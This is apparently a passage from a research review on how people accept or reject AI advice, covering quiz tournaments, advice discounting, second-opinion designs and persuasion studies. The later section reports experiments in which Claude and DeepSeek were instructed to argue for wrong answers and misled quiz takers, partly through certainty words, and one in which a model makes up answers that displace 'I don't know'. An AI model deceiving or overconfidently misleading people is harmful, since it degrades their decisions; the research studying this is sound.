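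The result can be explained without confirmation bias. When one AI agrees with a team and the other disagrees, the team doesn't know which side is right, but its own side usually is. The same chart lists 209 cases with this split in which one side was right. The team and the AI that agreed with it were right in 184 of them, and the other AI was right in 25, so the odds favored keeping the answer by more than seven to one.

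In those 209 cases, teams changed their answer 7 times out of 25 when the lone AI was right and 3 times out of 184 when it was wrong, so they were much more likely to follow it when they should have. Never following it would have lost the seven corrections but saved three right answers, while always following it would have meant giving 184 wrong answers. A team that sensibly treated a second opinion as evidence could have made the same decisions.

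Bias may still have affected these decisions. In the preprint, when one AI supported a team's wrong answer, confident teams kept it in 17 of 21 cases and unsure teams in 3 of 10. Confidence could make players dismiss the other AI's reasons without reading them properly, but players are also right more often when they are confident. Showing bias would require evidence that the agreeing AI influenced teams more than its track record justified.

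In one game, players overcame this kind of agreement. One AI, Magicarp, supported their answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, and one player said they trusted the second AI's citation more because it referred to the wording of the question. The team switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct.

### When teams gave up right answers

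In the published chart, teams gave up a right answer 6 times out of 52 when they and the two AIs gave three different answers, and never when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Gor and colleagues write instead that over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. That conflicts with the table, where following two AIs that agreed was 100% accurate, because a team that gave up a right answer for the AIs' wrong one would have been counted there as making a wrong choice.

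Teams were therefore most likely to give up a right answer when nobody supported it and the AIs didn't agree either, though six cases are too few to say much about why. When one AI supported the team, players gave up only 3 of 184 right answers.

These counts leave out some of the harm that AI advice can do. On a question whose answer was Luxembourg City, the AIs suggested Bonn and Brussels, and QANTA reports that teams that had discussed Luxembourg were drawn toward those suggestions. If a player says "Luxembourg" but the team settles on something else, the study records the team's initial answer as wrong. The AIs may then keep the team from returning to the right answer, and the data would not show this as over-reliance.

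Conversely, advice can look harmful when it does no harm. The answer to a question on Bruegel's painting *The Peasant Wedding* was "bowls". The players were considering pies, and the AIs suggested pies and loaves of bread. QANTA lists this as a case of AIs misleading people, but the players didn't have the right answer before they got the advice.

### Which explanations people trusted

Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each AI explanation, including its length, whether it contained quotation marks and how many words it shared with the question. Eight of these were GPT-4o's ratings of qualities that are harder to count, such as whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question. The researchers then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which of two explanations the players chose.

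The features that best predicted whether an answer was right differed from those that best predicted what players chose. GPT-4o's rating of question understanding distinguished right from wrong answers with 76% accuracy, and its rating of the coherence of the reasoning did so with 72%. Quotation marks were among the best predictors of players' choices, at 70%, followed by similarity in meaning to the question, at 66%. Whether the explanation cited specific clues as evidence was the only feature in the top ten for both.

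GPT-4o may have known the answers to many of the questions and rated explanations highly because the answers were right. Players who didn't know the answer couldn't have used that signal, so the results don't necessarily show that people were trusting superficial features. Also, 59% of the AIs' answers were right, so calling every answer right would already be 59% accurate. The 76% is 17 points better.

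The results for people rest on only 90 choices, while the results on correctness rest on 3,720 AI answers. With 57 features tested, two or three would look significant by chance even if none mattered. Quotation marks predicted the players' choices with 70% accuracy, which is too high to dismiss easily, but citing evidence predicted them with only 58% accuracy, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Quotation marks may also be more than a superficial feature, because an explanation that quotes the question gives players something to check, as in the game where they abandoned Magicarp's answer.

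Teams also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues. This is again a correlation. Distinctive clues may make an answer both easier to explain and easier for players to recognize once they see it.

### Learning over the tournament

Teams seem to have become better at using their AIs. The share of wrong final answers on the bonuses fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament. On the hardest questions, when the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at the start and 87.5% at the end. Gor and colleagues call this "discernment", although it measures how well teams chose between two AIs, not between their own answer and an AI's.

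They argue that teams must have learned something, because teams guessing blindly between two AIs would have stayed near 50%. But 27.1% is well below 50%, which suggests the first rounds contained few such cases or the questions were unusually misleading. Each round also had its own theme, so a change in topic could look like learning. And as teams found out which AIs were good, they could draft better ones and raise their scores without getting better at judging individual answers.

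The draft gives clearer evidence that players learned about the AIs. In the in-person tournament, teams' ranking of the AIs by value had a correlation of 0.74 with the points the AIs earned on bonuses, where 1 would be a perfect match. The online correlation was 0.43, which could be due to chance with only eight AIs. In-person players had more opportunity to talk to each other about the AIs, so some may have learned from gossip rather than observation.

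Teams that were good at trivia were not always good at using AI advice. Teams of middling ability struck the best balance between accepting and rejecting it. One strong team rejected too much correct advice, and one weak team accepted too much wrong advice. There were only nine teams, so these results are closer to anecdotes than to a pattern.

### Letting an AI answer alone

On tossups, an AI could buzz in and answer before its human teammates could check the answer. Teams could then mute it, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game but left its bonus advice available. In one game, a question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat, and an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

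The AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes, compared with 20.0% for people, and eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. The exception was a strong team that muted too much. Gor and colleagues had to estimate the scores teams would have had without muting, because they couldn't know whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had stayed silent.

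Teams timed their muting poorly compared with an ideal policy that knew in advance how each AI would perform. They muted too late 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time, and the early mutings came 9.8 questions too soon on average. The researchers also state that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, but this cannot be right, because even if every late muting had been only slightly late, the average would be at most about 1.8 questions early. It is safer to conclude that teams usually waited for several mistakes before muting an AI, but sometimes gave up on one after a bad start.

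### What the researchers recommend

Gor and colleagues make five recommendations for people who build AI assistants:

- Let users turn an AI on or off by topic or difficulty, instead of all at once.
- Put the confidence scores of different models on a common scale.
- Show users where the AI has succeeded and failed during their work together.
- Point out when the AI is confident in an area where the user tends to struggle.
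- Base explanations on evidence that the user can see, such as particular clues.

None of these suggestions was tested in the tournament. The advice on evidence has the most support, from both the players' comments and the correlations. A running record of successes would help users decide when to switch answers, provided it counted disagreements separately.

Drawing attention to an AI's confidence is riskier. This is meant to reduce under-reliance, but the same study found that confidence scores were a poor guide when teams had to choose between answers, so builders would have to make the scores more reliable first. Teams also often had good reason to keep their answers, so a prompt that made them switch more often could lose more right answers than it gained. The researchers warn that others could misuse their results on under-reliance to encourage blind trust in AI.

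The tournament's small size limits all of these conclusions. The 1,440 decisions came from nine teams answering 420 different bonus parts, so many decisions involved the same people or questions. One of the paper's authors and two question writers also played, and the builder of the top AI had written one of the question sets. It isn't clear whether this gave anyone an advantage. If the AI were nearly always right, teams would have fewer of its mistakes to catch, and rejecting its advice would more often be a mistake.

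Random assignment would help most with the questions the tournament left open. Gor and colleagues suggest experiments that vary confidence levels or explanation quality, to see which changes people's decisions. TRAILS's *QANTA 2026* announced a second tournament for June 2026, with the same cooperative format and clues that could include photographs, maps and diagrams. With pictures, the tournament would test whether teams can still use an AI well when a question depends on material that people read more easily than the AI does.

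## Why people turn down correct advice, and what helps

The quiz teams adopted a right answer from their AIs more than nine times out of ten when they needed one. Most people accept correct advice far less often. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, people who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one only 34% of the time. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which point to different remedies.

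### People see only their own reasons

Psychologists have found that people tend to give other people's advice too little weight. When two estimates are about equally good, averaging them is a sensible rule, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. An early review put the figure between 0.2 and 0.3, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), so people seem to discount advice less than researchers once thought.

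The usual explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. A student who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 remembers the facts and guesses that led there. The student doesn't know how the adviser reached 1830, so that date looks poorly supported even if the adviser had better reasons. Consistent with this explanation, people take more advice when a question is hard or when they say they know little about the subject.

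Information about the adviser can partly make up for the missing reasons. In the pooled data, people moved 48% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was good, 37% when the description was neutral and 32% when it suggested the advice was poor. People therefore treated an unknown adviser almost like a bad one. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people weigh the risk of bad advice more heavily than the possible benefit of good advice. They also conclude that only an adviser's apparent quality mattered, not actual accuracy. This is less certain, because they could code accuracy for just 35% of the results and left it out of the analysis that compared the predictors.

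Extra advisers don't help as much as they should. Yaniv (2012) notes that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If that total is 40%, each adviser's share falls from 20% with two advisers to 5% with eight, while the person's own guess keeps 60%. If all nine guesses were equally good, each should get about 11%.

Different habits can produce the average of 0.39. One person might always move 39% of the way toward the advice, while another ignores it on 22% of questions and moves halfway on the rest. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analyzed over 100,000 judgments from 49 studies, sorting them by whether people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Overall, people compromised most often and seldom adopted advice outright, but in some studies they declined more often than they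 compromised. When a question has only fixed options, people who would have compromised may keep their own answer.

If people reject advice because they can't see the reasons, showing them the reasons should help. Berger and colleagues had data on explained AI advice in four of their ten datasets, and found that explanations made no clear overall difference to either discernment or willingness to switch. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because several of the explanations were just heat maps or highlighted words, not arguments a person could follow.

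Other causes probably contribute. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring, in which people stay close to their first estimate and give the advice too little thought. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* argues that people discount advice because they are both confident in their first decision and have little trust in the advice. These explanations are hard to separate, because someone who can see only their own reasons will presumably also be more confident in their own answer.

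Discounting advice may also be a reasonable habit that people bring into the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but notes that trusting too much can do them serious harm in everyday life. Salespeople, for example, have a reason to mislead that strangers in an experiment lack. The habit could explain why people discount advice from an AI with a good record, though it wouldn't make their answers more accurate.

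### People favor opinions close to their own

People may also look for advice that confirms what they already think. Yaniv gave people other opinions to combine with their own, for a total of three to nine. Participants gave weight to the opinions near their own and ignored the distant ones, a habit he calls egocentric trimming.

Ignoring outliers is often a good idea, but it is a mistake to identify them by their distance from one's own guess instead of from the group's. In an invented example, a student dates the canal to 1905 and four advisers say 1865, 1870, 1872 and 1900. A student who trims egocentrically keeps only the advice of 1900 and averages it with 1905, which gives about 1902. A student who trims around the consensus starts from the middle of the five guesses, 1872, drops 1900 and 1905, and averages the rest to get 1869, the right year. Yaniv's analysis of his real data likewise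 found that trimming around the consensus improves accuracy.

As with the quiz teams, people might be using agreement as evidence. If so, they should also count three advisers' agreement with each other, but people who trim advice egocentrically ignore it.

The experiment had no AI advice, and its questions had numerical answers. When there are only two fixed options, no opposing opinion is nearer to a person's own than another, so any bias would have to work differently, perhaps by making people read opposing reasons less carefully. There is less evidence of bias on such questions. Vodrahalli and colleagues report that people changed their answers more when the advice agreed with them. But in their statistical model, they counted movement toward the person's first answer as positive and movement away from it as negative, so agreeing advice would score higher even if people moved equally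 far in both cases.

### Distrust of algorithms

Some people may reject AI advice simply because it comes from an AI. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and they call the opposite preference algorithm appreciation. Lu, Wang and Yin note in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) that earlier experiments found both, in different settings.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested whether the source of advice alone changes how people respond to it. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person in census data earned at least $50,000. They answered on a sliding scale, saw advice and answered again. Half saw the advice next to a picture of a person and half next to a picture of a computer. Both groups got the same advice, which the researchers had made from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants. They told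 everyone that it was 80% accurate.

| Task | Which source participants expected to do better | Moved after "human" advice | Moved after "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |

People used the AI's advice more on the three tasks where they expected an AI to do better, and less on sarcasm, where they expected people to do better. Among those who switched their preferred option, the label did not clearly affect how far they moved. This suggests that people first decide whether the adviser is worth listening to, and that the label affects only this decision.

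On paintings, participants gained 11.8 percentage points of accuracy from advice labeled "AI" and 7.1 from identical advice labeled "human". On sarcasm, they gained 3.3 points with either label, even though they used the "AI" advice less often.

These results are evidence against a general dislike of algorithms. People seem to have beliefs about which tasks suit an AI, and to rely on those beliefs even after an experimenter has told them how accurate the advice is. But people counted as "moved" if they shifted the slider by at least 3.5% of its width, even if they only became surer of their first answer, so the percentages aren't rates of switching. And when the researchers repeated the painting task and described the advice as 65% or 95% accurate, belief in the AI no longer predicted use of its advice in the same way.

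Experts may care less about whether advice is labeled as AI or human. The researchers also asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy skin lesions, this time with advice from a real AI. The dermatologists shifted their answers 29.7% of the time when the advice was labeled AI and 29.8% when it was labeled human, and their accuracy rose by about six points in both groups. Those with more years of practice were less likely to use the advice, whatever its label. But dermatologists normally get human advice from colleagues they know, and an anonymous "human" may be no more persuasive than a machine.

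### Counting the same information twice

A person and an AI often look at the same evidence, and people tend to forget this when they combine the AI's opinion with their own. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring about an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists used an AI trained on about 250,000 X-rays. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet seeing its assessments didn't make them more accurate on average.

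The average combined two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's assessment made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly that a patient did not have a condition, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

Suppose that one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that a certain shadow on an X-ray is six times as common in patients who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should now put the odds at 6 to 9, a 40% chance. An AI also reports 40%, based on the same shadow. Its report adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies by six again, which gives odds of 36 to 9, an 80% chance, and concludes that the patient probably has pneumonia even though the AI put the chance below half.

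Counting the same evidence twice can lead someone to turn down correct advice while believing they have followed it. When the person and the AI share an error, it instead makes the person surer of a wrong answer. Moehring suggests training AIs to focus on information people aren't already using, so there would be less to count twice. He also suggests teaching people to combine probabilities, but says this is hard.

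### Overconfidence and neglect of the AI

In another experiment that Moehring described to Krass, people judged whether statements were true with help from an AI that gave the probability of each being true. When the AI was very confident, people could have matched its accuracy by copying its answer, but they did worse than the AI and sometimes overruled it even when it gave a probability of 95%.

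Overconfidence in one's own information or giving too little weight to the AI's could produce this behavior. Suppose a fact-checker's own information favors "false" by 4 to 1 and doesn't overlap with the AI's, which favors "true" by 19 to 1. Together they favor "true" by 19 to 4, so the fact-checker should switch. An overconfident fact-checker might treat their own information as favoring "false" by 20 to 1, which would tip the combined odds to 20 to 19 for "false". A fact-checker who gives the AI too little weight might treat its 19 to 1 as only 3 to 1, and the combined odds would then favor "false" by 4 to 3.

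A single decision to turn down correct advice can't show whether someone overrated their own judgment or misjudged the AI's. Moehring and his colleagues compared people's judgments with those of an ideal reasoner, and concluded that the fact-checkers were mostly overconfident, while the radiologists' mistakes came almost entirely from misjudging the AI. Moehring's explanation is that radiologists learn how reliable their own readings are over years of judging X-rays, but haven't learned how reliable the AI's are.

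The radiologists were the clearest experts, and overconfidence was not their main problem, which complicates the idea that experts reject advice because they overestimate themselves. Berger and colleagues also compared people of low, medium and high ability, and found no systematic differences in how willing they were to take advice or how well they told right advice from wrong. Better performers should be choosier when the AI is no better than they are, so people may not adjust for their own ability.

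The right remedy depends on why people turn down the advice. Showing people their own past mistakes might help someone who is overconfident, but a radiologist who already judges their own readings well would need to see the AI's record instead. Moehring's experiments used classification programs, which give a probability that can be compared with an ideal calculation. He notes that generative AI has no such natural benchmark, so it is harder to tell whether chatbot users make the same mistakes.

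### Letting a second person decide

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which nobody has to be persuaded. They call it the hybrid confirmation tree, or HCT:

1. A person answers the question without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI answers the same question separately.
3. If they agree, their answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person answers independently and breaks the tie.

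Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and the AI classifies it as cancerous. With ordinary AI advice, the dermatologist would see the AI's diagnosis and decide whether to change their own. Under the HCT, a second dermatologist examines the mole and makes the final diagnosis.

To test this on their ten datasets, the researchers took answers that people had given without AI advice, formed every possible pair of a first person and a tiebreaker, and worked out what the HCT would have decided. In all ten datasets, the HCT was more accurate than people who had received AI advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

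The HCT was also compared with AI advice that came with an explanation, using another 50,390 choices by 1,423 people under 16 conditions. The HCT was more accurate in 11 conditions, about equal in two and worse in three, all three of which were from the hotel-review task. People working alone did barely better than chance on that task, so adding a second person helped little.

The HCT's advantage comes from disagreements where the AI is right. People who saw the AI's answer accepted it in 34% of these cases, whereas tiebreakers chose the same answer as the AI in 71%. The tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend, and because they were different people, they might well avoid the first person's mistake. The comparison can't separate these two advantages.

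When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. Questions that fool an AI often fool people too, and a person who has already answered correctly has an advantage over someone who hasn't answered yet.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 typical cases. It covers the 340 or so in which the first person and the AI disagree.

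| Method | Right answers when the AI is right (210 cases) | Right answers when the AI is wrong (130 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides after seeing AI advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| HCT | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| Always follow the AI | 210 | 0 | 210 |

On these averages, the HCT does no better than following the AI every time. Its main benefit over the AI alone may be that a person has endorsed every final answer. Berger and colleagues say the law and public expectations often require this in fields such as medicine.

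The HCT can beat the AI in some circumstances. It overrules the AI only when two people separately reach the opposite answer, so it helps when two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. If everyone's errors are independent, the formula that Berger and colleagues give for the HCT implies the following condition, where p is each person's accuracy and q is the AI's:

[p / (1 − p)]² > q / (1 − q)

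If each person is right 70% of the time, the left side is about 5.4, and the HCT does better as long as the AI is less than about 84% accurate. In practice the limit will be lower because people and AIs share some of their errors.

The HCT takes up a second person's time, since it needed a tiebreaker in between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Part of its advantage over ordinary advice therefore comes from asking more people. People of low ability gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when their tiebreaker was a high performer, but lost about one point when the tiebreaker was also a low performer. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tiebreakers, since they would see only the disputed cases.

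Nobody in these datasets worked under the HCT. A real tiebreaker would know that the first person and the AI had disagreed, and might guess which answer came from which. The HCT also suits questions with two options, because with more options the tiebreaker can give a third answer and leave the disagreement unresolved. And people who judge advice as well as the quiz teams did would do worse under the HCT, since those teams accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice far more often than the tiebreakers did.

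### Showing a second opinion

A simpler approach is to let one person decide and show them a second opinion next to the AI's. Lu and colleagues tried this in three experiments with online workers, who judged whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15. The workers saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so over-reliance here means agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, and under-reliance means disagreeing with it when it was right, regardless of what the worker would have answered alone.

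In the first experiment, 428 people saw either the AI's verdict alone or the AI's verdict with another worker's. Some of these second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, and others from workers who agreed with it about half the time or less. Every kind of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, but none significantly changed accuracy.

Among the workers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 points and under-reliance rose by about 6. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so on 20 reviews a person would avoid 0.6 mistakes and make 0.9 new ones. If the same changes held for other AIs, this kind of second opinion would help only when the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

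Some of the 516 participants in the second experiment were told that the second opinion came from another AI. The source made no clear difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

These results were poor partly because the second opinions weren't very good. The rates at which the workers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong imply that the group that agreed with it most was right on about 72% of the reviews, the middle group on 52% and the group that agreed least on only 42%. Participants might have done better with an adviser who was more accurate than the AI or made different errors. Another reason is that participants relied on the AI less when the second opinion contradicted it, whether the AI was right or wrong, but didn't rely on it more when the second opinion supported it.

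In the third experiment, 336 people either had no second opinion or could ask for one by clicking a button. Only about a third of those with the button used it. Overall, the groups with the button still rejected more correct advice than the group without it.

Lu and colleagues then looked at the 31 people who had requested at least one opinion from workers who usually agreed with the AI. They matched each with a similar person who had no button. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in under-reliance. This result is promising but weak. The researchers ran the analysis after seeing the main results, people who ask for help may differ in ways that the matching missed, and the rise in accuracy from 69% to 73% could be due to chance. People also asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% of reviews) than when it was right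 (47%).

### Advising only when it is likely to help

An AI can also withhold advice that would probably be wasted. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, built a system called TeamRules that decides case by case whether to give advice. After the person answers, the system estimates how likely its own answer is to be right and how likely this person is to accept it, given how confident the person and the system each are. It also accounts for the time and effort that a disagreement takes.

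For a question with two options, where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, their rule simplifies to this. The system should advise when

s·(2r − 1) > k

Here r is the probability that the advice is right, s is the probability that the person will accept it, and k is the harm of a disagreement as a fraction of the harm of a wrong answer. Suppose ten disagreements do as much harm as one wrong answer, so k is 0.1. Advice that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving to someone who has a 50% chance of accepting it, because 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.3, which is more than k. If the chance of acceptance is 10%, the result is 0.06, which is less than k, so the system should stay silent.

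When the system withholds correct advice that a person would have rejected, it saves them time but leaves their wrong answer in place. Under the rule, the chance that they will accept advice matters only because interruptions take time. If they took none, the system should give advice whenever it is probably right, however stubborn the listener.

TeamRules can also reduce under-reliance more directly, by learning advice that a particular person is likely to accept. Wolczynski and colleagues simulated a doctor who diagnosed heart disease with 90% accuracy in men and 60% in women, but was 97.5% confident in both cases. TeamRules disagreed with this doctor less often than an AI that always advised did, but when it disagreed, its advice was more accurate and more confident, and it corrected more diagnoses overall.

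In another simulation, the person was right 83% of the time and the AI 78%. Constant advice made decisions worse even when disagreements carried no penalty, while TeamRules either improved them or did no harm.

All the doctors and other experts in these results were simulated, and they accepted advice according to the kind of formula that TeamRules was designed to learn. Real people might be less predictable. They might also take silence as a sign that the AI agrees, which would make them more confident in wrong answers whenever the system withheld advice because it expected them to reject it. The system also needs a trial period with each person to learn where they make mistakes and when they change their mind.

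### Which error is more common

In every 1,000 cases across the ten datasets, people kept about 139 wrong answers that the AI could have corrected and gave up about 26 right ones. Under-reliance was about five times as common as over-reliance. If people continued to reject 66% of right advice and accept 20% of wrong advice, over-reliance would be more common only with an AI that was right in fewer than about 23% of disagreements.

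The experiments by Lu and colleagues found a different pattern. In the matched group without second opinions, people agreed with the AI on 61% of the reviews it got wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they disagreed with it on about 21% of the reviews it got right. The rate of over-reliance was much higher, but the AI was wrong on only five reviews, so people made about three mistakes of each kind on average.

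Some of this difference comes from the definitions, since Lu and colleagues also counted mistakes that people would have made alone. But when people see the advice may also matter. People in the movie-review experiments saw the AI's answer before committing to one, so they had no answer of their own to defend. Most chatbot users also see the AI's answer first. Asking people to answer first may protect them from wrong advice but also make them harder to correct.

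A more accurate AI shifts the balance toward under-reliance even if people respond to advice as they did before, because it gives them more correct advice to reject and less wrong advice to accept. A more persuasive AI shifts the balance toward over-reliance. Counting these errors doesn't measure which kind does more harm. A dermatologist who rejects correct advice to biopsy a mole may miss a cancer, while one who accepts mistaken advice to biopsy it puts the patient through an unnecessary procedure. A clinic might reasonably tolerate many unnecessary biopsies to avoid one missed cancer.

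## How AI models persuade people toward right and wrong answers

A persuasive adviser helps people when it is right and harms them when it is wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by having people and language models argue for both right and wrong answers.

### Truthful and deceptive persuaders

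The study included 1,242 people recruited online, 888 as quiz takers and 354 as persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions, a mix of trivia, common illusions and forecasts. 180 quiz takers worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

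| Persuader | Argued for | Quiz takers chose that answer | Accuracy | Compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Person | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Person | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 |

On two-option questions, the share of people who followed truthful advice should equal accuracy. Here the two figures don't quite match, so the differences between groups are safer to use than the exact levels.

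People working alone were right 70.2% of the time, so most of those who chose the right answer after talking to Claude would have chosen it anyway. The last column is therefore the better measure of persuasion. Assuming persuaders only moved people toward the answer they argued for, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers people would have got wrong alone and led them to the wrong answer on about 22% of those they would have got right. For human persuaders, the figures were about 26% and 11%.

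These rates give a discernment score, d′, of just under 0.6 with both Claude and a person, so people were no better at telling right advice from wrong when Claude was the persuader. The threshold for accepting advice, c, was about 0.5 with Claude and 0.9 with a person, which means people accepted Claude's advice more readily.

Whether that helps depends on how often the persuader is right. If the advice were right half the time, Claude's listeners would average about 68.8% accuracy, slightly less than people working alone, while human persuaders would make no difference. Claude's advice would have to be right more than about 55% of the time to raise accuracy at all, and more than about 62% to raise it further than a human persuader's would. Most chatbots are probably right more often than that on ordinary questions. But their mistakes aren't random and may cluster on hard or obscure questions,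 where people also know less and are easier to mislead.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People working alone were right 75.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for right answers and fell to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones. On the trivia and illusion questions, which both experiments used, people followed DeepSeek toward right answers about as often as they had followed the human persuaders (91.9% for DeepSeek, 89.8% for humans), but followed it toward wrong answers more often (34.7% for DeepSeek, 28.2% for humans). The human figures come from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human persuader. Still, the comparison suggests that Claude's advantage in persuading people toward right answers may not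 extend to other models.

The models became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders did not. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about one point per question, which would leave it about four points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek began about seven points ahead and lost nearly all of that lead by the end.

The decline was clear only when the models argued for wrong answers, so people were becoming more discerning, not just more stubborn. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount a model once they had caught it arguing for something false. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop with human persuaders. These analyses were exploratory. Half of the advice was also deceptive, which gave people far more chances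 to notice false advice than a chatbot that is usually right would give them.

### Confident wording

Liu and colleagues also looked for what made the models persuasive. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for a person, and used longer sentences and harder vocabulary. It also used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" that express complete certainty.

A statistical model attributed about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly eight-point advantage to maximizers. Milder intensifiers and hedges such as "maybe" explained none of it. Word count seemed to matter when the researchers considered it alone, but its effect was unclear once they included the other features.

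Confident wording is at best a partial explanation. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive. The researchers counted maximizers but didn't vary the models' use of them, so these words may simply accompany something else that persuades people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models won political arguments against people while using fewer maximizers. Adjusting for expressions of certainty didn't reduce the AI's advantage. A better test would have one model make the same argument in confident and in cautious language.

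### Explanations for right and wrong advice

Many early experiments found that people became more accurate when an AI explained its advice. A good explanation should help people tell right advice from wrong, because the reasons for a wrong answer should look worse. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these experiments the AI was more accurate than both the person and the team. With such an AI, anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their accuracy, even if they ignore what the explanation says.

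Bansal and colleagues picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. In every condition, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their accuracy significantly more than showing the AI's confidence did. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

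Showing people the evidence for and against the AI's verdict helped only a little. In a pilot study with three groups of 50 workers, one group saw the words that supported the verdict highlighted, and another saw the words on both sides highlighted. Workers who saw both sides over-relied on the AI less, but those who saw only the supporting words were more accurate overall. The main study tested an adaptive version, which showed one side when the AI was confident and both when it wasn't. This didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

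Canceling effects would also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. This account fits less well with Berger and colleagues' finding that explanations didn't clearly make people more willing to switch. The effect may depend on the task and the kind of explanation. Quiz players saw explanations in prose instead of highlighted words, but they still seemed to choose between explanations partly by features that were poor guides to whether the answer was right.

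### A ready answer instead of "I don't know"

Quiz experiments usually make people choose an answer, but outside the laboratory people can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice changes how often people decline.

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could leave any question blank or write "I don't know". Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that the model would almost always make up a wrong answer. From the second experiment on, participants saw answers the model had given in the first.

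| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: AI on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: AI on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3: AI on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4: AI shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The figures for experiments 2 to 4 come from the groups that had no money at stake. In the fourth experiment, people without AI were right on 27% of questions, declined to answer 35% and were therefore wrong on about 38%. With AI advice, they were wrong on about 92%. Of that 54-point increase, 34 points came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer and 20 from questions they would otherwise have got right. The usual measure of over-reliance counts only right answers that became wrong, so it would miss most of the harm here.

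People with AI were also much more confident. In the second experiment, they reported an average confidence of 76% but were right 10% of the time, while those without AI reported 30% and were right 28% of the time.

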